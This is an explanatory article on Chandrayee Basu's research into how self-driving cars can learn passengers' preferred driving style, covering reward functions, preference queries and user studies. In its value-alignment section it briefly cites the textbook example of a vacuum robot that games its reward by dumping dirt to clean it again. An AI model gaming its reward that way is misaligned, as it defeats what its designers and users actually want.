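# Chandrayee Basu on learning how people want a robot or self-driving car to behave

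## Who is Chandrayee Basu, and how does the work relate to value alignment?

Chandrayee Basu is a computer scientist whose doctoral research at the University of California, Merced, was about how a self-driving car can learn the way its passenger wants it to drive. A car can drive in many different ways and still reach its destination without hitting anything. It can leave a long or short gap, brake early or late, and let another car merge or close the space. Engineers tend to make these trade-offs once for everybody, but Basu (2019) writes in the dissertation *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that a very conservative car makes some passengers impatient, while an aggressive one makes cautious passengers uncomfortable and distrustful.

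Learning how people want a robot or self-driving car to behave is part of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually value. Driving style is a small, convenient case because people can ride in a simulated car and report whether it drives as they like.

Three papers make up the core of the research. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had the robot ask people why they preferred one trajectory (the path and speed of a car over a few seconds) to another. In 2019, Basu wrote a paper with Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık of Stanford about preferences that change with events on the road.

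### From architecture to robots

Basu came to engineering from architecture, a move that began in India. In the dissertation's acknowledgments, Basu credits Alice Agogino, an engineer at UC Berkeley, for a first project in wireless sensors and machine learning, and Aaron Steinfeld, a roboticist, for an introduction to human-robot interaction. Basu's early papers were mostly about buildings. The online bibliography *Chandrayee Basu* lists work from 2013 to 2015 on personalised daylight control, forecasting solar power for a NASA building, and counting the people in a room from its carbon dioxide. Basu turned to cars with a 2016 review of trust between people and autonomous vehicles.

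Basu received a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science in 2019, under Mukesh Singhal. Anca Dragan, who studies human-robot interaction at UC Berkeley, worked with Basu remotely, partly by discussing equations over email, and sat on the dissertation committee. Basu collaborated with Dragan's group but was not a member of it. The 2018 paper lists UC Merced as Basu's affiliation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre, described the paper as the work of Dragan and "two researchers from UC Merced" in its announcement, *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning from Richer Human Guidance”* (2018).

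Basu's later publications are about language. At Stanford, Basu was first author of *Med-EASi* (Basu, Vasu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset and set of models for rewriting medical text in plain words. With a Cornell affiliation, Basu was second author of *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a small language model to draw hypotheses from the medical literature. *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026), with Basu as third author at Amazon, helps conversational agents recover when a user's request is ambiguous or unsupported.

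### Reward functions and where the weights come from

In the first chapter of the dissertation, Basu describes a car that needs to change lanes while another car comes up from behind in the target lane. It can pull in ahead of the other car, or slow down and pull in behind. The right choice depends on the passenger, because someone who puts safety well above efficiency wants to go behind, while someone who likes speed wants to go ahead.

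To act on such a preference, the car needs it in the form of a number. A reward function is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, and the robot picks the behaviour with the highest score. Basu uses the simplest common kind, a weighted sum:

R = w·φ

Here φ (phi) is a list of features, which are measurable properties of the behaviour such as speed or distance to other cars. The weights w measure how much the person cares about each feature. The lane change looks like this with two features and some invented numbers.

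| Trajectory | Speed | Distance | Reward for a hurried passenger (weights 0.75 and 0.25) | Reward for a cautious passenger (weights 0.25 and 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Merge behind | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The road and the two manoeuvres are the same for both passengers, so the difference in weights alone reverses the choice. Basu's actual driving model has seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, distance from the road's edges, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. A reward function can express only what its features measure, so a passenger who hates jerky braking can't teach that preference to a car with these seven.

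The harder problem is finding the weights. A designer can choose them by hand, or the robot can infer them from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task. The second approach is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers a reward function by looking for weights under which the demonstration scores at least as well as every alternative. Weights of zero meet this condition, because every trajectory then ties, and many other sets of weights usually do too. Basu draws on maximum entropy IRL, which handles imperfect demonstrators by assuming that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward, so poor trajectories are rare but possible.

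Both versions still use a person's behaviour as evidence of what they want. The 2017 study gave Basu reason to doubt this for driving, since people may want a car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had already found a way to do without demonstrations. People struggle to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints, and they struggle just as much to give a trajectory a numerical score. They find it far easier to say which of two trajectories they prefer. The robot asks them to do this in a series of comparison queries and infers the weights from their answers. The method constructs each pair of trajectories by volume removal, which chooses the next question based on how much of the robot's belief the answer is expected to rule out.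 In simulated driving, this reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct them, and the team then tested it with real people. Basu's 2018 and 2019 papers both build on this method.

### What the robot learns from one answer

People make mistakes in comparisons. They misjudge a gap, or hardly care which trajectory they get. The robot therefore needs a rule for how far to trust an answer, and Basu uses an assumption called noisy rationality: people usually, but not always, choose the option they value more. For trajectories A and B,

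P(person chooses A) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

The number β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the chance of a mistake falls to zero. In the lane change above, where each passenger's two options differ in reward by exactly 1, a person picks the better option about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% at β = 5. The formula also predicts many mistakes when two trajectories have nearly equal rewards and few when one is much better.

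The robot begins with a belief about w, a probability for each possible set of weights. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer, given w and the question)

Each answer raises the probability of weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of weights that made it unlikely. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the hurried passenger and the cautious one, and the passenger chooses to merge behind, then at β = 1 the probability of "cautious" rises from 50% to 73%. A second such answer raises it to 88%. At β = 5, a single answer raises it from 50% to 99%.

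That speed helps only if β is right. A robot that assumes β = 5 for a passenger whose real β is 1 will be almost certain after one answer, and about a quarter of the time it will be wrong. Basu warns that β plays a significant role in getting the model right. Basu chose this form of noise over more elaborate models of human choice partly because it had represented people reasonably well in earlier work.

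Another drawback of comparisons is that each answer gives the robot little information. A demonstration gives it a whole trajectory that the person supposedly considers best. A comparison shows only that one trajectory beats another, and Basu notes that learning a reward function with a deep neural network can take more than 1,000 of them. In the dissertation, Basu looks for a middle ground, with questions that people find easy but that give the robot more information. One kind follows the comparison with a question about which feature mattered most, and another links several comparisons into a chain.

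### Value alignment as a game

Basu's published views on value alignment are mainly in the first, fourth and last chapters of the dissertation, with a short statement at the start of the 2018 paper. They are about robots and the people who use them, and give no basis for attributing to Basu a wider position on the risks of AI.

The usual worry about reward functions is that the designer will write down the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Basu shares this worry but adds that even a reward function written without error reflects the designer's preferences, and the passenger may want different weights. The 2018 paper says that the choice of what a robot optimises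 "should be up to the end-user".

In the last chapter of the dissertation, Basu writes that people do not always know what they desire, which makes a correct reward function very hard to define. One remedy is to observe how people generally behave and apply inverse reinforcement learning, but people differ in their preferences and circumstances, so a reward function fitted to people in general may not suit any individual. Basu therefore aims to align a car with one user's preferences. This goal is narrower than the chapter's starting idea that AI should act in the best interest of society. For example, a passenger's preference for following closely also affects the driver in front. In practice, the research keeps that conflict small by leaving out reward functions that, for instance, favour crashing, so the passenger chooses within limits that someone else has set.

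Basu's learning method adapts cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a framework from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The acknowledgments thank Hadfield-Menell for informal advice. The framework treats value alignment as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. This fixes two problems with ordinary IRL. First, a robot that copied its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning has a reason to teach it.

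Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second point with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a staple at 0.52 and a paperclip at 0.48, their best choice when working alone is two staples, worth 1.04. But a robot that starts out knowing nothing about the person's preferences, and assumes they are doing what would be best alone, will infer that they strongly prefer staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that they value the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

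In Basu's version of the game, the robot's moves are questions and the human's moves are answers. The robot updates its belief after each answer and asks again, for as many rounds as the person can manage without mental overload. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that the best joint strategy need depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about the reward, which supports a design where the robot carries only its belief from one question to the next. The human in the original game observes the reward exactly, but Basu's passenger is only "noisily aware" of it, and β accounts for that noise.

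Basu makes a larger change by assuming that the human does not know how the robot learns. The passenger in this model says which trajectory is better without considering what the robot will infer from the answer. Basu argues that solving the full game takes too much computation and that people do not solve games in everyday decisions anyway. Basu adds that the shared reward leaves the game with a single equilibrium, one pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. That doesn't follow in general, because players with identical payoffs can have several equally good ways to coordinate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this issue for later work. Basu's problem is tractable mostly because the formula for noisy rationality fixes the human's behaviour in advance, so the robot only has to respond to it.

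The drawback is that the model no longer includes teaching, the main attraction of the original game. Basu argues that people who know they are training a car might give answers that make them look considerate, hiding selfish preferences they would actually like the car to follow, but that being a teacher might also make them think harder about what they want. She leaves the question open and suggests trying different versions of the game, partly to see how each affects people's trust in the car.

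Basu also acknowledges limits to the assumption of noisy rationality. Real people avoid risk and favour the short term in ways that a single β cannot capture. Basu cites research suggesting that modelling these biases wrongly can do more harm than treating them as plain noise. A deeper difficulty is that a passenger who keeps choosing the slower car may value safety highly or may overestimate the danger, and the answers look the same in both cases. Basu does not think the assumption holds at all for accidents, and the research does not try to learn how people would want a car to behave when a crash is imminent.

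## Do people want a self-driving car to drive as they do?

Basu and colleagues' 2017 study tested whether passengers prefer a driving style that differs from their own. Earlier research on learning driving styles assumed that people want a car to drive as they do. A car's owner would then be the obvious person for it to learn from, and an aggressive driver's demonstrations would produce an aggressive car. Back-seat drivers seem to support this assumption, since they want the person at the wheel to do what they would do. Basu and colleagues doubted it because being a passenger is a different experience from driving.

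### The experiment

Fifteen students took part, 12 of them aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31. In the first session, each drove a 9.6-mile simulated track, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. The track had 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a light.

The students came back later as passengers in the simulated car. The team had combined six of the 14 tasks into four test tasks, and the car performed each one in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own and another student's. The team had recorded the aggressive and defensive styles from demonstrations. For each test task, the students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, how much they would want it for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving.

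The students did not know that one of the cars was replaying their own driving. To hide this, the team changed the scenery and the models of the other cars, presented the tasks in a new order and shuffled the four styles. In pilot tests, some people still recognised their own driving from quirks caused by the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. So the team adjusted the brake and steering and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway. The smoothing did not change the gaps between cars, so a student who followed closely still did so in the replay.

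### The defensiveness score

To compare the styles, the team needed a number for how cautious each one was. They took measures from earlier traffic research, mostly distances and time gaps for the expressway tasks, and speeds and braking distances for the junctions. They reversed the sign of measures such as speed so that a higher value always meant more caution. They then normalised each measure across the students, which puts metres and seconds on a common scale, and averaged the results:

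defensiveness score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Here each z is one normalised measure, and n is the number of measures for the task, which ranges from two for a right turn to five for the longer tasks. Under the usual normalisation, 0 is the group's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A student who enters a junction at average speed (z = 0) but turns unusually slowly (z = 1) would score 0.5. A student's overall score is the average of their scores on the four tasks.

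The score shows only how cautious someone is compared with the other students, so a high score does not mean they drive safely. It also gives every measure equal weight, although a passenger may care much more about one than another.

### What the students preferred

Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Both the results and the range of styles offered varied by task.

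| Test task | Score of the aggressive car | Score of the defensive car | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change lanes when the car ahead slows, then merge back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive on average, not significant |
| 2. Change lanes with a fast car approaching, then merge into steady traffic | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive, significant |
| 3. Stop at a light, then turn left | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive, significant |
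| 4. Turn right on a green light | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

The first task looks like an exception, though its two reference cars were only about half a point apart, compared with more than two points on the other tasks. Several students had driven more defensively than the "defensive" car but still liked it best, which made the average choice more aggressive than the students' own driving. Some did seem to find their own caution excessive. One student, unknowingly watching a replay of their own driving, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

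Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive as they *think* they drive. On each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred and perceived styles were strongly correlated (r = .86). But 46% to 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only .40.

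### How strong the evidence is

Fifteen students is a small sample, and the main test appears to treat each of their choices as a separate observation, since it has 60 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of students multiplied by the number of tasks. But a student who likes caution on one task probably likes it on the others too. Four choices from one student are therefore weaker evidence than one choice from each of four students, and the true p-value is probably higher than .012.

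The figure of nine out of 15 is also weaker evidence against people's own driving than it first seems. The other six students gave their own style the top rating, or a share of it, on all four tasks. Someone choosing one style at random for each task would pick their own all four times once in 256 attempts. On average the students preferred a more cautious style than their own, but a large minority were happy with their own. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) overstate the result in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* when they cite the study as finding that all drivers prefer a more defensive style.

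Some students struggled with the steering or brakes in the simulator, and those with a year or less of driving experience could not use it properly. These students may have disliked their own replay because it was clumsy, rather than because it was aggressive. The simulator also didn't move, so passengers could not feel the car brake or turn. Because the students chose from only four styles, the study could find which of the four they preferred but not the style they would ideally want.

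The conclusion about perceived style is the least secure. The students had some idea of how they drove. A correlation of .40 is weak but not zero, and they were wrong less often than someone guessing at random among four styles, who would be wrong 75% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview. People who think they drive well may say that a style is theirs *because* they like it. The two ratings would then be highly correlated even if people's beliefs about their own driving had no effect on what they wanted from a car. A better test would be to have people describe their driving before the rides and see whether the descriptions predict their choices. The team did ask beforehand how conservative or adventurous the students were, but most placed themselves near the middle of the scale, so the answers varied little.

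### What later studies found

Most later studies also find that people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, but the studies differ on how much more cautiously and for whom. The question is not settled. Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, say that earlier studies converge on the benefits of copying the driver's style, while Schwager and colleagues call the research inconclusive.

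Craig and Nojoumian (2021), in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), the participants' own driving averaged 0.48 and the driving they wanted from the car averaged 0.38. The score combines six driving behaviours, each rated cautious, moderate or aggressive. The difference is modest, because lowering one behaviour by one step reduces the score by about 0.08.

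Craig and Nojoumian also concluded that people who trust AI want a car that matches their own driving. Their evidence is that the difference between the two scores was not statistically significant in this group. But that doesn't show that the two scores are the same, because a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a smaller group. To support the claim, they would need to show that the difference was smaller among people who trust AI than among those who don't.

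In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) repeated the secret replay in a moving simulator. Thirty-two people in Germany completed the rides on a winding rural road. They rated a passive style 8.40 out of 10 for comfort, the replay of their own driving 7.06 and a sporty style 5.80. Only 18% clearly recognised their own driving, which fits the 2017 finding that people are poor at identifying it. But the car controlled its own speed throughout, so the replay reproduced only their steering.

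Letting people set the driving style themselves avoids limiting them to four options. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive a motion simulator and then adjust an automated car on a touchscreen until they were comfortable. With the settings they chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and left more distance to the car ahead. The speed and distance results are more informative than the others, because a computer may well steer more smoothly than a person whatever the settings.

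Averages like these can hide differences between people. In *MAVERIC*, a 2023 study with a motion simulator, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues found that how much people liked a car that drove like them depended on their personality and on whether they tended to drive fast. It also depended on how similar they *thought* the car's driving was to their own. This last link has the same two possible explanations as the 2017 correlation.

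"Driving like me" can also refer to several aspects of driving. In a thesis on comfort in automated vehicles, Peng found that people, including thrill-seekers, rated a defensive style as the most comfortable. But the results suggested that matching a person's own driving on some measures, such as speed, could make them more comfortable, while copying their jerky sideways movements could make them less comfortable.

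Fewer studies have used real vehicles, and they give less support to the idea that more caution is always better. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, recorded 42 Mercedes-Benz employees driving on a German motorway, then took them along the same route in an automated car that drove defensively, with a safety driver at the wheel. Twenty-three drove much like the car, and the other 19 drove more aggressively. On a scale from −3 to 3, the first group rated comfort at 2.26 on average and the second at 1.83, but the car's similarity to their own driving made no difference to how safe they felt.

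Vasile and colleagues interpret this as a preference for one's own style. But the study compared two groups that both rode only in the same defensive car. The faster drivers may have wanted a car that drove as they do, or one somewhere between their own style and the very cautious one they got. They may also be harder to please in general.

Over-cautious driving was also one of the main frustrations of commercial robotaxi riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 people in China who had used the services within the previous six months. Some riders, though, felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were careful and obeyed the law. Deng and He did not compare the riders' preferences with how they drive, so the interviews don't confirm or contradict the 2017 result. They do show that a company can't satisfy every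 rider just by making its cars more defensive.

### Why demonstrations can teach the wrong preference

These findings are a problem for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Suppose someone merges ahead of other cars when driving but would rather merge behind them as a passenger. IRL would correctly infer that this person puts a high weight on speed when driving. A car using that weight would then drive them in a way they dislike, and more demonstrations would only strengthen the estimate. The error lies in assuming that people drive the way they want to be driven, so a more accurate algorithm would not fix it.

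One solution is to learn a person's driving style and then make it more cautious. Basu and colleagues suggested learning how much people's preferred style differs from their own. Schrum and colleagues built a system whose neural network represents a driver's style as three numbers. The system can shift these numbers to make the car more or less aggressive while largely preserving other habits, such as how much time the driver spends in the left lane. The system still needs a way to determine how large the shift should be. In the 2017 study, the difference between preferred and actual style varied significantly between tasks, so a fixed adjustment is unlikely to work.

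Another solution is to ask people to demonstrate the driving they want. Vasile and colleagues tried this on the return half of the manual drive. On their scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), participants averaged 0.36 when demonstrating the ideal automated car, which was not significantly different from the 0.38 of their normal driving. The automated car they rode in afterwards averaged 0.18, yet 26 of the 42 participants then chose its style as one they would like. They could choose more than one style, so some may have liked their own as well. Even so, the demonstrations gave little indication that so many would accept a much more cautious car, which supports the 2017 paper's warning that people may be unable to demonstrate the driving they want.

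A car can also learn from corrections that people make while it is driving. Schwager and colleagues tested this in a motion simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. The participants steered while the system controlled the speed, always keeping to the legal limit. They overrode or adjusted its speed for 55% of the driving time. A second version learned from these corrections by averaging the driver's speed with its own, on the assumption that people tend to react late and overcorrect. The share fell to 23% with this version, and 40 of the 43 participants were more satisfied with the speeds it chose. Everyone tried the learning version second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

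Corrections are better evidence than ordinary demonstrations because people make them in response to the car's driving. However, they require attention and a pedal, and a passenger in a fully self-driving car may have neither. The car therefore needs another way to find out what they want, such as asking them.

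## Does a robot learn more by asking people why they prefer something?

A car that can't rely on its passengers' driving can show them two trajectories and ask which is better, but each answer gives it very little information. In their 2018 paper, Basu and colleagues had the car also ask why. It learned more from the two answers together than from the same number of plain comparisons, both in simulation and in a small study with students. But people can only give reasons that are already on the car's list of features, and much of the later research is aimed at getting around this limit.

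### How the method works

A comparison-feature query, which the 2018 paper calls a rich query, has two parts. The car shows the passenger two trajectories that start from the same position in the same traffic and asks which they prefer. It then asks them to pick from the list the feature most responsible for that preference. The car uses both answers to update its belief about the weights w, then chooses the next pair of trajectories.

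The car interprets the comparison with the usual formula for noisy rationality. Basu and colleagues wrote a similar formula for the feature answer. It assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. That contribution depends on how much the trajectories differ on the feature and how much the person cares about it:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β w_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

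Here Φ_f(A) is the total value of feature f along trajectory A, and the sum is over all features. This β is separate from the one for comparisons because people may be better at answering one kind of question than the other.

Suppose trajectory A scores 1 higher than trajectory B on both speed and distance to other cars. The car assigns equal probability to the passenger being hurried, with weights of 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for distance, or cautious, with the weights reversed. Either passenger would value A more by 1, so choosing A leaves both probabilities at 50%. But if asked why, at β = 2.5, the hurried passenger would give speed as the reason 88% of the time and the cautious one 12%. If the passenger gives speed as the reason, the probability that they are hurried rises from 50% to 88%.

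Asking the two passengers to choose between a faster trajectory and one that keeps more distance would also distinguish them. But with seven features, two trajectories often differ in several ways at once, and asking which feature mattered helps the car identify the reason for the choice.

To combine the answers, the car multiplies their probabilities:

P(choice and feature, given w) = P(choice, given w) × P(feature, given w)

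This assumes the two answers are independent given w, so a passenger who misjudges which trajectory is better can still tell the car what matters to them. But the formula allows reasons that don't fit the choice. Someone who likes a lot of distance might choose a car for its speed even though it drives closer to others, then name distance as the reason. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that would count only reasons consistent with the choice.

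The printed formula also handles dislikes badly, because it ignores the sign of the difference between the trajectories but keeps the sign of the weight. Suppose a passenger hates being near the edge of the road and gives that feature a weight of −0.9, with 0.1 for speed, and the trajectories differ by 1 on both. The road edge determines the choice, yet at β = 2.5 the formula predicts that the passenger will name it only 8% of the time. Removing the sign of the weight would raise this to 88%. The problem matters in practice because one of the seven features is highest at the road's edge, so most passengers would give it a negative weight. It may just be an error in the printed formula, since the one the team used to estimate β from people's answers does remove the sign.

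### How the car chooses its questions

The car chooses each question by volume removal. When it applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the probabilities in its belief add up to less than 1 until it rescales them. The amount lost is the volume removed:

volume removed = 1 − P(answer)

P(answer) is how likely the car thought the answer was beforehand, so surprising answers remove more. Since the car doesn't know which answer it will get, it averages over all of them:

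expected volume removed = Σ P(answer) × [1 − P(answer)] = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

The expected volume removed is highest when every answer is equally likely, so the car picks questions whose answers it can't predict. But an answer can be unpredictable because the car hasn't learned what the passenger wants or because the passenger has no preference between the options. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that volume removal doesn't distinguish these cases. If the two trajectories are identical, the passenger chooses at random, and the expected volume removed is 1 − (¼ + ¼) = ½. That is the highest possible score for a question with two answers, though the car learns nothing from the answer. A question that all hurried passengers would answer one way and all cautious passengers the other way also scores ½ if the two types are equally likely.

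Comparison-feature queries have the same flaw. With two trajectories and seven features there are 14 possible answers, and identical trajectories make all 14 equally likely, which again gives the maximum score.

Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at one that is only better than similar questions. It therefore misses the true optimum, which is a useless question comparing two identical trajectories. Basu's car had some further protection against asking such questions because it chose from a fixed pool. Each trajectory in the pool was the best one for some plausible reward function, so identical pairs were probably rare.

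Bıyık and colleagues, who included Dorsa Sadigh, one of the inventors of the volume removal method, proposed using information gain instead:

information gain = car's uncertainty about the answer − passenger's uncertainty about the answer

A question with identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while the question that separates hurried from cautious passengers scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The team tested both rules with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The 2018 paper had mentioned information gain as a possible alternative but had not tested it.

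Questions chosen for information gain can still be strange. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the passenger must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and starts reversing. The car could learn something about the weights from the answer, but little about how anyone wants to be driven. Katz and colleagues instead used pairs in which each trajectory was optimal for some likely set of weights, much like the pairs in Basu's pool.

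### What the simulations found

Basu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated passengers, whose true weights they knew. They built a pool of 7,000 questions from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. They then ran the experiment for 20 true reward functions, asking up to 40 questions for each.

When the simulated passengers never made mistakes, the car learned better from comparison-feature queries on all four of the team's measures. The largest effect was on the probability the car gave to the true weights (F = 374, where a higher F means a larger effect relative to the remaining variation). The queries did much less to bring its best guess closer to those weights (F = 4.9, p = .02). The car also lost less reward when it drove according to what it had learned (F = 10.1).

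The advantage remained when the simulated passengers made mistakes. The team ran each condition 100 times, so even small differences would have been statistically significant. The passengers' β for comparisons also differed between methods, so these runs don't isolate the value of the feature answers.

In another test, the team varied how reliably the passengers named the right feature while the car continued to assume β = 2.5. The car learned more slowly as the answers got worse, but even with random answers it did about as well as with comparisons alone.

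In all these simulations, the passengers chose features using the same formula that the car used to interpret their answers. The results show how much a car could learn if real people follow that formula, which these simulations can't test.

Real passengers may also be unable to say which feature mattered. Basu and colleagues had simulated passengers answer "I don't know" when the formula gave all seven features nearly equal probabilities. The car then learned only from the comparison. For one true reward function, allowing this answer raised the final probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. The total probability of all weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both figures).

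The team then let the car predict when passengers would say "I don't know", so that it could avoid questions they couldn't answer. To the team's surprise, the two probabilities fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as low as when the car never asked about features.

Basu and colleagues suspected that volume removal worked poorly with the new model. One possible reason is that a question with 14 possible answers can score up to 13/14, while one the car predicts the passenger will skip can score at most ½. The car would then avoid questions people are likely to skip, even when it could learn a lot from the comparison alone.

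Modelling people's uncertainty can help a robot learn. Bıyık and colleagues' robot learned faster when they added an "About Equal" option to ordinary comparisons and included it in the robot's model. The robot treated "About Equal" as evidence that the two options had similar rewards, whereas Basu's car learned nothing from "I don't know".

### How real people answered

Before the main study, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few people to estimate β. For comparisons, β averaged 5.65 when a feature question followed and 1.6 when it didn't. At these values, if two trajectories differ in reward by 1, people choose the better one 99.6% and 83% of the time, respectively. Most participants also felt that the feature questions made them better at comparing.

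Being asked why may have made people think harder about their choices, but the two methods also asked about different trajectories. The comparison-feature method chose pairs that differed on very few features, so people had less to weigh up. The differences were also small overall, which affects the estimate of β because β measures accuracy relative to the difference in reward. Someone who is right 90% of the time on pairs with similar rewards gets a higher β than someone who is equally accurate on pairs with very different rewards. To find out whether the follow-up question itself helps, the team would need to show everyone the same pairs and ask only some people for a reason.

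The main study had 10 students, each with at least a year of driving experience. They answered 20 questions of each type and could skip the feature part if unsure. The car learned one reward function from each set of answers. The students then compared the trajectories that the two reward functions produced in 10 new test scenes, and they preferred the one from the comparison-feature method 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency.

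Both methods used the same number of questions, but comparison-feature queries required up to 40 answers instead of 20. The study therefore doesn't show that asking why is better than spending the same effort on more comparisons. In theory, it could be. A comparison gives at most 1 bit of information and a choice among seven features gives at most 2.8, so a comparison with a reason can give up to 3.8 bits, while two comparisons can give only 2. Real answers give less because people make mistakes, so answering the question would require a study that matches the number of answers or the time spent.

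The students didn't seem to mind the extra work. They rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 on average for usefulness, and all of them said they would answer such questions to help the car learn.

### Features that the designer left out

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs features that people can understand. The designer also has to think of them in advance. If the feature that mattered, such as jerky braking, isn't on the list, the passenger must say "I don't know" or name another feature, which could mislead the car.

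One solution is for people to teach the robot the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) used β to detect when a feature is missing. If no weights explain a person's correction well, the robot estimates a low β. It treats this as a sign that its list of features is incomplete, rather than that the person is careless, and asks for "feature traces".

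To give a trace, the person moves the robot from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, they might start with the robot's arm above a laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. A neural network then learns the feature from the order of the positions. Traces in the team's experiments averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length provides 741 ordered pairs, far more than a single comparison does.

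Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features to a simulated arm, with 10 traces each. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones, but the team had told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, which is a serious limitation for a car whose passengers just feel uneasy.

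Katz and colleagues had the car find the missing feature itself. They started with four hand-made driving features and trained a neural network to add a fifth from each person's comparisons. Fifteen people answered 100 questions for training and 75 for testing. The extra feature improved predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. It also made the learned driving styles more personal. With the hand-made features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all participants.

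The drawback is that the learned feature has no name. It combined aspects of speed, direction and distance from the other car, and differed for each person. A car could use it to predict someone's choices but couldn't offer it as a possible answer to the question "which feature mattered most?"

### Reasons in people's own words

Another approach is to let people describe what matters to them. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did this with pictures of mushrooms and descriptions of flights. Their system also learned from what people left out. If someone preferred one mushroom for its colour and shape, the system treated weight as irrelevant and created extra training examples by swapping the two mushrooms' weights while keeping the same preference.

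In the flight task, the team used the language model GPT-4 to turn people's descriptions into a list of relevant features. The system needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward function than a system that learned only from choices. Peng and colleagues present the method as an improvement on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's choices between answers. But the flights had only eight known features, such as price and number of stops. The team acknowledge that swapping features is harder in ordinary text, where it might mean exchanging the toxicity of two answers and nothing else.

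They also measured effort in 36 people, split into three groups of 12. Those who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. Those who also described the relevant features in words did not take significantly longer, which is odd because they had more to do. With such small groups, differences between the people may explain this. The participants were following preferences the team had assigned to them, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own.

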